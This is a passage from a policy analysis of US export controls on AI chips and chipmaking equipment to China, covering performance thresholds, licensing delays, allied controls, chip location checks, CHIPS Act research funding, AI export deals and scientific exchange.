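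## Lowering the cost by changing the rules: scope, licensing and allies

Even if a rollback would win back few Chinese customers, Washington could make the controls cheaper for American companies. It could stop restricting chips once they are old, decide licence applications faster, and persuade allies to adopt matching controls. It could also check where chips end up instead of requiring licences for whole countries. Faster licensing need not give China more computing power, as higher performance limits would.

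### Limits that rise with the technology

A fixed performance limit covers more products every year as chips improve. The main threshold, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, is just below the score of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (312 × 16 = 4,992). If the limit rose as chips improved, American companies could regain sales of older chips, and Nvidia would have less reason to design slow chips for China.

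The United States long followed a similar policy on chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* explains that under this "sliding scale", China could buy better machines over time but stayed several years behind the best. The Biden administration signalled that it would end this approach. Three other cases show how Washington has eased its technology controls.

In October 1995 the Clinton administration decided to let companies sell computers to civilian buyers in China without a licence if they performed up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second. By early 2002 the limit was 190,000 million, or 27 times as high. Officials kept raising the limit because ordinary business computers kept reaching it. They decided each increase case by case, without a formula, and Congress made them wait 180 days, later cut to 60, before it took effect. In 2001 the Government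 Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the administration for justifying the increases poorly.

The government loosened its encryption rules next, in January 2000. It had limited exports of encryption software by the length of the secret key, but foreign companies were already selling products with strong encryption. It dropped the length limit for most private buyers and asked exporters to submit to a one-time technical review and file reports afterward.

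Congress had written the strict satellite controls into law, so it had to act before they could be eased. In 2013, about 14 years after the controls took effect, it gave the president power to ease them. By then, a European manufacturer had sold satellites that contained no American parts and could be launched on Chinese rockets. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took over licensing for most commercial satellites and had processed 8,175 applications for spacecraft items by June 2023, according to its *BIS Licensing of 600-Series, 9x515, and Firearms Items*. But the ban on satellite exports to China remained, so the change mainly helped sales to friendly countries.

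The computer and encryption cases support relaxing a control when buyers can easily get the same product elsewhere. That argument is weaker for AI chips because Huawei can't make enough of them, so even an American chip no better than Huawei's would add to China's total computing power.

A limit tied to chip generations could work as follows. BIS would identify the newest generation on sale, count back a fixed number of generations, and let China buy chips up to the best TPP of that older generation. With Nvidia's chips as the measure, the limits would be:

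| Newest generation on sale | Limit one generation behind | Limit two generations behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 4,992 (A100) | 2,000 (V100) |
| Blackwell (B300) | 15,832 (H200) | 4,992 (A100) |
| Blackwell's successor | 36,000 (B300) | 15,832 (H200) |

A two-generation lag would set almost the same limit as the current threshold while Blackwell is the newest generation, and would free the H200 from controls once Blackwell's successor went on sale. A one-generation lag would free the H200 immediately, and the B300 when that successor went on sale. The 21,000 limit in the January 2026 rule also falls between Hopper and Blackwell, but it is fixed, and BIS still reviews each sale below it.

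Nvidia's chip generations have come about two years apart, so a two-generation lag would keep China roughly four years behind in the chips it could buy. *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, a blog post, proposes a similar lag for equipment, about two generations or two to four years. ITIF's waiting period of 6 or 12 months is much shorter. Under the six-month version, most Chinese buyers could already buy Nvidia's B300, which went on sale in 2025.

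The formula would need safeguards. BIS would have to fix the bit length, because the B300 scores 36,000 at 8 bits but 54,000 at 4 bits. Otherwise, a change in chip design could raise the limit by half. Nvidia could also bring forward the next increase by giving a modest upgrade a new generation name. BIS could prevent this by basing the limit on the best chip on sale four years earlier.

An indexed limit weakens the control even if China stays the same number of generations behind. In the example, the two-generation limit more than triples when Blackwell's successor arrives, and China could buy any number of the newly permitted chips. A volume cap, such as the one in the H200 rule, would reduce that risk. The gain for American companies also depends on Beijing, which has kept out most of the H200s that Washington licensed. The best argument for indexing is that it would make American policy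 predictable. But if Congress passed the AI Overwatch Act with the lock on thresholds in the April text, BIS could not raise the limits until the lock ended.

### Faster decisions on licences

When BIS takes months to approve a harmless sale, the American company can lose the order without any gain in security. Such delays matter because BIS has approved most applications for China, 71.4 percent in 2022 by one count. Officials gave Congress similar figures, testifying that BIS had refused or returned about 26 percent of 5,064 applications, or 30.1 percent in a separate count (Shepardson 2023).

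These rates are a poor measure of how strict BIS is. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, points out that companies rarely apply if they expect a refusal, and that the totals mix sensitive goods with ordinary ones. From 2018 to 2022, BIS approved an average of about 93 percent of the applications it decided, but 73 percent when CSET included those BIS returned without a decision. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) checked 76 of the 17,801 approvals for China between October 2017 and September 2022 and found none that broke the rules, though this doesn't show that the rules were strict enough.

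Approvals for blacklisted companies have since almost stopped. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for SMIC and Huawei, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16 new licences, for unusual cases such as closing operations in sanctioned countries. These counts can't be compared directly with the 2022 approval rates.

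BIS processed about 30,500 applications from all countries in 2025, roughly a fifth fewer than in 2023. Its average decision took 62 days, compared with 60 in 2024 and 38 in 2023. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) used the 2023 figure for comparison in a July 2026 letter to BIS, while BIS prefers to use the 2024 figure. By these figures, almost all of the slowdown came before Trump took office.

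However, an average of completed cases leaves out applications still pending. In early 2026, CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 technology exporters, most of them large chip companies. Of those that answered, 56 percent said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. The median was 210 days for companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for the others, of which there were only seven.

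The US-China Business Council, a business lobby, surveyed 31 companies that July. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 31 percent had applications pending for one to two years, and that 82 percent had pending applications for goods with comparable alternatives from foreign suppliers. Companies with long delays had more reason to answer both surveys, and nobody checked their answers, so the surveys can't provide a reliable average. They do suggest a backlog that BIS's own figure would miss.

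Staffing is one likely cause. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, even as its work grew. Enforcement positions rose from 171 to 247. BIS has since lost about a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware. The administration's fiscal 2026 request would add little to licensing. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) allots $103.4 million of a $121.8 million increase in defence-related funding over fiscal 2024 to enforcement, and $6.3 million to the office that includes licensing.

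More staff would not speed up an application that is waiting for a political decision. Several companies told CSIS that BIS appeared to hold applications for China at the last stage until its leaders issued guidance. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, tells companies to call him if they want a licence approved. This may help large companies with access to him, but it is a poor way to handle 30,500 applications a year.

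CSIS recommends adding technical experts, automating status updates, and letting career officials decide routine cases. The *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, introduced in April 2026, would require decisions within 90 days, an explanation to the applicant after 120 days, and quarterly public reports (congress.wiki, 2026). BIS already has a 90-day deadline, so the reports might do more than the new deadline by showing Congress whether BIS was short of staff or its leaders were delaying decisions.

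None of this would weaken the controls unless Congress made approval automatic when BIS missed a deadline. Better licensing could strengthen them. GAO found that the Defense, Energy and State Departments lacked easy access to all the information BIS held on applications, and that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations to fix both problems and to plan its workforce for the long term.

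### Trusted buyers and regular reviews

BIS could also stop requiring a licence for every shipment to reliable customers. Under its validated end-user programme, it approves a facility once, and suppliers can then send listed goods there without separate licences. Samsung and SK Hynix had this status for their chip factories in China until the end of 2025. In its annual report, BIS calls the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and says it now controls the factories' capacity and level of technology.

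Reuters reported in December 2025 that Washington had approved annual licences for the two companies' equipment shipments in 2026. The licences let the factories keep running but leave their owners dependent on an American decision every year. That is costly for companies that plan factories over many years and for the American toolmakers that supply them.

BIS had a security reason for the change. A standing permission lets a factory in China keep improving, and its workers can take what they learn to Chinese employers. A multi-year permission with the same caps on capacity and technology would reduce the uncertainty without allowing the factories to expand. BIS could withdraw it if a company broke the terms, but not to win a concession in trade talks.

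Consulting companies before issuing rules could reduce mistakes in them. BIS has six technical advisory committees where companies can explain, for example, that a proposed limit would restrict an ordinary product. Zheng reports that BIS has cut most of their meetings since 2025, and half of the companies surveyed called this their main procedural problem. BIS usually objects that warning companies gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Closed committee meetings would reduce that risk, although the companies represented there would learn of a rule before their competitors.

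Scheduled reviews would serve a similar purpose after a rule takes effect. BIS could be required to decide every year or two whether to keep, raise or lower each limit, and to publish its reasons. Without such a deadline, officials have little reason to remove a control that no longer works. The CSIS report *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch 2024) proposes that Commerce survey American toolmakers on how many Chinese orders they lose and to whom. The survey would give the reviews better evidence than companies' public complaints, provided Commerce could keep the answers confidential.

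### What foreign toolmakers gain

If Washington restricts a machine that Japan or the Netherlands still sells, an American company loses the order and China gets an equivalent machine. American toolmakers told Reinsch and his colleagues that they had quickly lost business in Chinese factories to suppliers from other countries. One person in the industry described a Japanese toolmaker removing American parts and advertising its machines as outside U.S. export rules. In the first three months of 2024, Japanese companies sold China $3.32 billion worth of chipmaking machines and similar tools, 82 percent more than a year earlier.

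Reinsch calls the evidence of this shift preliminary, because toolmakers publish little about the orders they win and lose. Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's paper on allied controls, gives reasons to doubt that the damage has been large so far. Sales at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure was an estimate).

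Both accounts can be true, because the Chinese market was growing so fast that American companies could sell more while losing market share. Allen thinks Chinese factories were also stockpiling machines before further controls, which would have inflated the sales figures. The two papers differ widely on the share of its equipment that China makes itself. Reinsch puts it at 40 percent for 2023, while Allen puts it at 9.6 percent by value and cites an outside estimate of 15 percent.

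Allen found that the United States also lost manufacturing work, which sales figures don't show because the three American toolmakers kept the revenue. In 2021, their equipment sales to China were 1.6 times the value of such equipment shipped there from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1. The companies were supplying more of their Chinese customers from factories abroad, partly because some controls had applied only to goods made in the United States.

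### What allies can do under their own laws

Matching controls would stop foreign companies from taking these orders. Allies already have some of the necessary powers, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains:

| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Require licences for specific machines without an international agreement | Yes | Yes, used in June 2023 | Yes, used in 2023 for 23 types of equipment |
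| Restrict sales to named chip companies | Yes, through the Entity List | No, except through sanctions | No, its list covers weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Control foreign goods made with its technology | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

South Korea and Taiwan can also restrict named buyers, but their powers are narrower than Washington's. International agreements are little help. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on sensitive technology, requires consensus to add an item, so Russia, a member, can block additions. An addition can take three years.

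Allies could therefore control chipmaking machines more tightly than they do now, but would find it harder to cut off a particular Chinese factory. CSIS concludes that missing legal powers are only part of the problem, because allied governments also need enough officials to enforce controls and the will to impose them. The Dutch and Japanese governments allow their companies' engineers to work in Chinese factories where American engineers would need a licence. In its report for fiscal 2025, BIS still listed chipmaking equipment as an area of particular disagreement with allies.

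Such cooperation has lasted for decades before. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, Japan and most NATO countries coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through an informal Cold War committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom, finds that the list of restricted goods kept growing, enforcement weakened, and members resented American pressure. In the best-known failure, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which investigators linked to quieter submarine propellers.

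CoCom may still have delayed Soviet progress. In 1978 the official who had directed the Pentagon's export controls estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it obtained. Chinese companies are much better at this, and trade with China matters far more to America's allies. The lesson for chip controls is that allies are more likely to enforce a short list than a long one.

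### Negotiation or pressure

Washington can bargain with allies for matching controls or apply its own rules to companies in allied countries. Reinsch prefers bargaining, with shared intelligence or economic benefits as incentives, and thinks the United States would probably have to drop some restrictions in return. He suggests starting with equipment for older processors, at 14 and 16 nanometres, and for memory chips.

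Some of those concessions look riskier in 2026 than they did when he wrote, because ChangXin could use better equipment to make more of the high-bandwidth memory that China lacks. Washington could give up less by easing controls on equipment for flash memory, which stores files and photos, while keeping those on equipment for the memory used in AI chips. This would weaken part of the controls but could strengthen them overall if allies stopped supplying the most important machines.

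Trade deals give the administration another source of leverage. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that several countries have promised in trade agreements to align their controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement. Aligned controls cost American companies less than restrictions that apply only to them. But these promises could be fragile if an ally makes them to avoid tariffs and sees no security reason to enforce the controls.

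Pressure can work faster. If the United States ended Japan's and the Netherlands' exemptions from the widest version of the foreign direct product rule, many sales would stop at once, provided their companies obeyed. Allen argues that partial controls bring nearly all the costs of strict ones and few of the benefits, because China turns to other suppliers anyway. The Match Act would give allies a chance to act before American rules applied to their companies.

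Foreign toolmakers could respond by removing American parts, as the Japanese company reportedly did. That would be hard, since a single chip can bring a machine under the rule. But Washington would need allied governments to help detect violations, and several reportedly said in 2024 that they would not help enforce a wider rule. Negotiation backed by a credible threat therefore seems better than either approach alone, as long as Washington keeps the list short.

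### Checking chips instead of licensing countries

The November 2026 rule singles out five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. Most buyers there may have no plans to divert chips, but they all face delays unless they qualify for an exemption. BIS could instead exempt data centres that prove where their chips are and who uses them.

A location check can rely on the time a signal takes to travel. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts a limit on the distance:

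200 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Dividing by two accounts for the return journey. If the computer is in Singapore, a chip that responds this quickly cannot be in mainland China. A slower response does not prove smuggling, since networks can be congested, but repeated slow responses, or no response, would give BIS a reason to investigate. A smuggler might still defeat the check by stealing the secret key from the chip.

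In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries on the buyers and users of all kinds of exports. Automatic location checks could cover far more chips than inspectors can, and help BIS send its inspectors to suspicious sites.

They would not reveal whether a Chinese developer was renting the chips remotely. Detecting this requires customer verification, in which the data centre confirms who its customers are, who owns them, and how much computing power they use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this as feasible in the near term because cloud companies already keep detailed billing records. The main weakness is that a customer can split its work among several providers, so regulators would need to combine the providers' records.

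Ansari is less optimistic about chips that measure or limit their own use, which might take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. BIS could therefore soon base an exemption on location checks and customer records, but not on these chips.

ITIF opposes any requirement to build location features into chips. It warns that foreign customers would fear American interference and that Beijing would say the chips contained backdoors. It would accept voluntary location checks as a condition of licences for buyers in countries of concern. The Chip Security Act would make location tracking compulsory.

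ITIF's concern about Beijing is reasonable, since Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about alleged security risks in the H20. But Congress had not required location verification at that point, so avoiding a requirement would not stop the accusations. Customers in Malaysia or Brazil might also prefer a location check to waiting months for a licence. Nvidia has already weakened the industry's objection by deciding to require location verification at some foreign data centres.

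BIS could start by exempting data centres that accept both kinds of checks and allow inspections, while still requiring licences for everyone else. This would lower the cost for honest buyers and give others a reason to accept the same conditions. The exemption would weaken the control if BIS accepted customer records without auditing them, because a data centre could hide a Chinese developer behind a local company.

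## Lowering the cost through research funding, scientific exchange and investment

Washington can also keep the export controls as they are and reduce some of the harm they cause. In May 2025 Steinfeld proposed three ways to do this: steady research funding for chip designers, fewer obstacles to joint research and to Chinese students, and Chinese investment in American factories that make older chips. He called the investment idea "admittedly unlikely" and thought easing scientific exchange might be no more likely. The Trump administration has also started a programme, which Steinfeld did not propose, to sell complete American AI systems to partner countries.

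None of these measures would soon replace the revenue that companies have lost in China. Research funding comes closest to addressing the critics' main objection, that the controls weaken American research.

| Measure | Likely size | Time to take effect | Security risk | Political chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public research funding | About $2.2 billion a year at the level Congress set in 2022 | Years | Low | Good, though each administration wants to run it differently |
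| AI exports to partner countries | Tens of billions of dollars, but few extra sales while chips are scarce | Months to years | Moderate, from smuggling and from rentals to Chinese companies | Good, since it is under way |
| Joint research and student visas | No sales; more researchers and better knowledge of Chinese work | Years | Low for published research, higher for factory know-how | Uncertain, since Trump has moved in both directions |
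| Chinese factories for older chips | Few sales; possibly better production skills | Several years | High if the chips go into weapons | Very poor |

### What the CHIPS Act pays for

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for the American chip industry. The Commerce Department controls $50 billion of it, $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. Congress mainly wanted to make the country less dependent on Taiwan, which makes more than 92 percent of the world's most advanced processors. The United States does about 12 percent of the world's chip manufacturing.

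Most large American chip companies, including Nvidia, design chips and pay others to make them, so little of the Act's factory funding reaches them. The funding helps toolmakers, because every new factory needs machines, and it is the part of the Act most likely to replace sales lost to the controls. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), 33 of the 49 projects that Commerce has funded are for chip manufacturing, and by April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded.

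The Act also created a tax credit, worth an estimated $24 billion, for building and equipping chip factories. The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 raised the credit from 25 to 35 percent of the investment. It also again lets companies deduct all their domestic research spending in the year they spend it, instead of over five years. The deduction reaches chip designers more directly than any CHIPS Act grant does, but it helps profitable companies most, which are the least likely to cut research when they lose Chinese customers.

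### Grants in exchange for shares

Trump has called the CHIPS Act "horrible", but his administration has kept it and changed the terms. In August 2025 Intel gave Commerce 9.9 percent of its shares in exchange for easier conditions on its award. The stake was worth $8.9 billion then and $44.6 billion in mid-July 2026. Commerce dropped Intel's unmet construction milestones and declared all six of the company's projects complete, because Intel had already spent as much as its $7.865 billion award. The government has a large paper profit, but it can no longer withhold money to make Intel finish the factories.

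Commerce now asks many new recipients for shares too. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave it stock worth $277 million for a grant of the same amount. Such a company gains capital, which is useful if banks won't lend, but its existing owners give up part of the business. If Commerce used the same terms for a company that the controls had hurt, the award would be more like an investment than compensation.

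### The cancelled research centre

The Biden administration had committed $7.4 billion of the research money to a National Semiconductor Technology Center, run by a nonprofit called Natcast. About 200 companies and universities had joined. They were to share equipment that few could afford alone, including an extreme ultraviolet lithography centre in New York and a prototyping plant in Arizona. In 2025, CSIS called the national centre "crucial" and called for "substantial and sustained public support" for it.

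Commerce cancelled the award that August, after it and the Justice Department concluded that the previous administration had set up Natcast illegally. Commerce also accused Biden's officials of trying to shield Natcast from "any real oversight or accountability", according to The Star's *US Commerce voids Biden's $7.4 billion semiconductor research grant deal* (2025). Natcast laid off its staff and closed the next month. Commerce later ended a $285 million institute for computer models of chip factories and one of three $100 million awards for chip packaging, the work of connecting and enclosing finished chips. The cancelled awards total about $7.8 billion.

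Since September 2025, Commerce has made awards directly to companies. By mid-July 2026 it had given $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials; $250 million to I-Pulse for chips that work in harsh environments; and $150 million to xLight for a new light source for lithography. It had also promised about $2 billion to quantum computing companies in preliminary agreements.

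Jamison (2026), in *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*, reported a further round of agreements, signed in July with GlobalFoundries and other companies. In October, Commerce made final awards of up to $389 million to four companies working on power chips and materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). In November, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) reported an award of up to $38 million to Diraq, a quantum computing company. These final awards total about $1.3 billion. The total excludes preliminary awards because some of them may since have become final.

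Little of this money supports the design of AI chips, and none of it replaces the shared equipment. Commerce published a new charter for the centre in April 2026 and plans to run it itself. But Commerce officials told GAO in May they had not yet contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all listed as members in the charter. GAO estimates that the change led to the loss of at least two years of planning and $64.1 million. Commerce agreed to produce a detailed plan.

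### How the research money compares with the modelled loss

By the summer of 2026, about four years after the Act passed, Commerce had spent only $506.8 million of the $11 billion, or about $127 million a year. Spread over the Act's five fiscal years, the full $11 billion would have been $2.2 billion a year. In ITIF's model, company research would fall by $1.4 billion a year if only the Entity List reduced sales to China, and by $13.6 billion a year if American companies sold no chips there.

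| Public research money | Per year | Share of a $1.4 billion loss | Share of a $13.6 billion loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As Congress provided it | $2.2 billion | 157% | 16% |
| As Commerce had spent it by mid-2026 | $127 million | 9% | 1% |

Congress therefore provided enough to cover the smaller loss, but very little of the money has reached a laboratory. More than two-thirds of what Commerce spent, $347.3 million, went to projects at its own standards institute, NIST. These projects mostly concern measurement, such as imaging beneath a chip's surface. That work is useful to the whole industry, but public spending on measurement does not replace what a company would have spent on its next product.

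Nvidia does not need replacement funding, since it spends far more on research in one quarter than Commerce spent from the fund in four years. Shared equipment would do more for smaller companies.

Steinfeld's best argument for public funding is that it could protect research in a downturn. After the technology bubble burst in the early 2000s, the telecommunications companies Lucent, Nortel and Motorola cut their research, and European and Asian rivals overtook them. American chip companies could face the same problem if the AI boom ended while China remained closed to them. A research fund that paid out more when the industry's revenue fell would protect against this. The Commerce Department's current method, in which officials pick companies and negotiate for shares, would probably be too slow.

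Steinfeld also worries that the United States is spending too little to compete with Beijing, which has announced three national chip funds worth about $87 billion since 2014. Matching that figure would be a poor goal. In 2020 about 22,000 Chinese companies registered as chip businesses to qualify for subsidies, though many specialised in unrelated trades such as seafood or online gambling.

Congress would have to approve any more money. The CHIPS Act's appropriations to Commerce ended with fiscal 2026, in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. Commerce has continued to sign awards, presumably with leftover funds. Research funding gives China nothing and has supporters in both parties, so it has a better chance than most changes to the controls. But Natcast's members have learned that a new administration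 can cancel a multi-year programme, and companies may be slower to join the next one.

### Selling American AI systems to partner countries

According to *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026), Washington now puts less weight on subsidising factories and more on supporting American AI computing as a whole. The main example abroad is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a package with every layer of an AI system, from chips and other hardware to data, models, security and applications. American diplomats then present the packages to foreign governments and companies.

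Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the programme's rollout as delayed and at times confused. Companies submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 groups on November 16, sixteen months after the executive order. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that a chosen package gets faster export control reviews, priority help from American officials, and priority referrals for federal financing. Since November 30, companies have also been able to seek support for a single deal without offering every layer.

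Agreements between governments can involve far more chips. On November 23 Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, worth "tens of billions of dollars", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). If the total were $20 billion to $30 billion over two years, annual sales would be:

$20–30 billion ÷ 2 = $10–15 billion

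That is more than the $9.6 billion a year that Nvidia's licensed sales to China would have brought in at their October 2026 rate. But the deal permits these exports without requiring anyone to buy the chips. Two-thirds of them are for data centres that American companies will operate in Qatar, and those companies might otherwise have bought the chips for a site elsewhere. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) similarly warned the administration not to use the export programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

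For now, the chip shortage matters more than any agreement. Until it ends, in January 2028 at the earliest, sending a chip to Qatar usually means another customer has to wait. New markets can offset lost Chinese sales only once supply catches up, and by then the Qatar deal will have at most a year left.

These exports could still help American companies in the long run. Huang's argument for keeping developers on American technology is stronger in countries whose governments, unlike China's, are not trying to replace American chips, especially if Huawei can later spare chips for export. But toolmakers gain little, because the packages contain no chipmaking machines.

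The administration is also making some new markets harder to enter. Three days after Commerce named the 33 groups, the remote-access rule added a licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it might also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status under the export rules. American-owned companies are exempt, so the burden falls on local companies, the same ones Huawei would try to win as customers.

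The security risk depends on who uses the chips after delivery. Qatar has accepted rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS is supposed to monitor compliance. BIS has little spare capacity, and each new agreement adds to its work.

### Joint research and Chinese students

Easing scientific exchange would cost the government almost nothing. Steinfeld argues that the United States gains more from joint research than China does, citing Wall Street Journal figures for 2017 to 2021:

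| Field | Joint work as a share of high-quality U.S. research | Joint work as a share of high-quality Chinese research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanoscience | 27% | 13% |
| Telecommunications | More than 33% | 10% |

These figures support a narrower conclusion. If each joint paper counts once for each country, the shares differ only because China produces more papers:

Nanoscience: 27 ÷ 13 ≈ 2.1

Telecommunications: 33 ÷ 10 = 3.3

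Scientists in China produced about twice as much high-quality nanoscience as those in the United States, and over three times as much telecommunications research. If joint work stopped, American science would lose a larger share of its output than Chinese science would, but the figures don't measure which side learns more from a given paper. CSIS reports that China also publishes twice as many papers on chip design and production as the United States.

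Joint work also lets American scientists see what their Chinese colleagues are trying. Steinfeld fears that China will develop chip technology along a path that Americans know little about. One of his examples is steady-state microbunching, which uses a particle accelerator to produce the light for lithography. The United States is working on a related idea, since Commerce's award to xLight is also for an accelerator light source. Openness would be especially informative in a field like this, but a leak would also do the most harm.

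Supporters of restrictions point to industrial espionage, which Steinfeld accepts is real, and to Beijing's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research. Washington also can't take back what a scientist has learned. But BIS already treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's country, which can require a licence. The rule does not cover research that scientists intend to publish, so universities can share basic science while hands-on work with controlled chipmaking processes is restricted. This division is sensible if universities and companies follow it.

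Broader measures have worked less well. Under the first Trump administration's China Initiative, an effort against espionage, the Justice Department brought several cases against professors that lacked evidence or had little to do with national security. The department closed the initiative in 2022. In the spring of 2025, more than 1,300 foreign students, many of them Chinese, lost their visas. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields.

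Trump then softened his position on Chinese students. In June he said a trade deal with Beijing would let them continue to attend American universities, and in August he said the country would admit 600,000. He can ease visa policy without Congress, so this measure may be more achievable than Steinfeld thought. But a doctorate takes about five years, and students have little reason to plan that far ahead on a promise that depends on a trade truce. Even a lasting change would not affect chip companies until those students had graduated and found work in the United States.

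### Chinese factories in the United States

Steinfeld's most unusual proposal is to invite Chinese companies to make older chips in the United States, possibly with CHIPS Act subsidies. For decades China let foreign companies into its market and learned from the factories they built there. He suggests that the United States do the same with the efficient, high-volume production of older chips, where Chinese companies are now ahead. China makes about 30 percent of the world's chips in the 50 to 180 nanometre range and, by one projection, will make 46 percent within ten years. Most American factories also make older chips, so better methods could spread widely.

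He compares this to carmaking. China required foreign carmakers to work with local partners, but those partners never fully caught up in petrol engines. Chinese companies did become leaders in electric cars, and European carmakers now form joint ventures to learn from them. The petrol-engine case shows that hosting a foreign factory does not guarantee that local companies will learn to compete.

Foreign carmakers also badly wanted access to China's huge and growing market, which was hard to enter any other way. Chinese chipmakers, by contrast, can already export older chips to the United States. Tariffs on those chips, which some lawmakers have proposed, would give Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to build American factories, much as limits on Japanese car imports did for Japanese carmakers in the 1980s. Beijing might still refuse to let companies share their know-how abroad. It has already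 restricted exports of equipment for processing critical minerals.

Most American weapons depend on older chips, and a Chinese factory owner might tamper with the chips or stop production in a crisis. But American officials could inspect a factory in Ohio, and the government could take control of it in an emergency, neither of which is possible with a factory in Shanghai that already exports the same chips. Steinfeld relies on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, to screen these projects. However, the committee mainly reviews purchases of existing businesses and some land deals, so it might not have the power to review a factory that a Chinese company builds from scratch.

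The plan would do little for the companies that the controls have hurt. American toolmakers might sell machines to the new factories, but Nvidia would recover no Chinese customers, and American makers of older chips would face a new competitor at home. Those chipmakers would have good reason to lobby against the plan, while the customers who might gain from cheaper chips are scattered across many industries.

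Subsidizing Chinese chipmakers to build in the United States would need an act of Congress, because the law bars CHIPS Act money from going to companies under the Chinese government's jurisdiction. In 2025 Banks and Warren criticized Nvidia just for planning a facility in Shanghai, so neither seems likely to vote for such subsidies.
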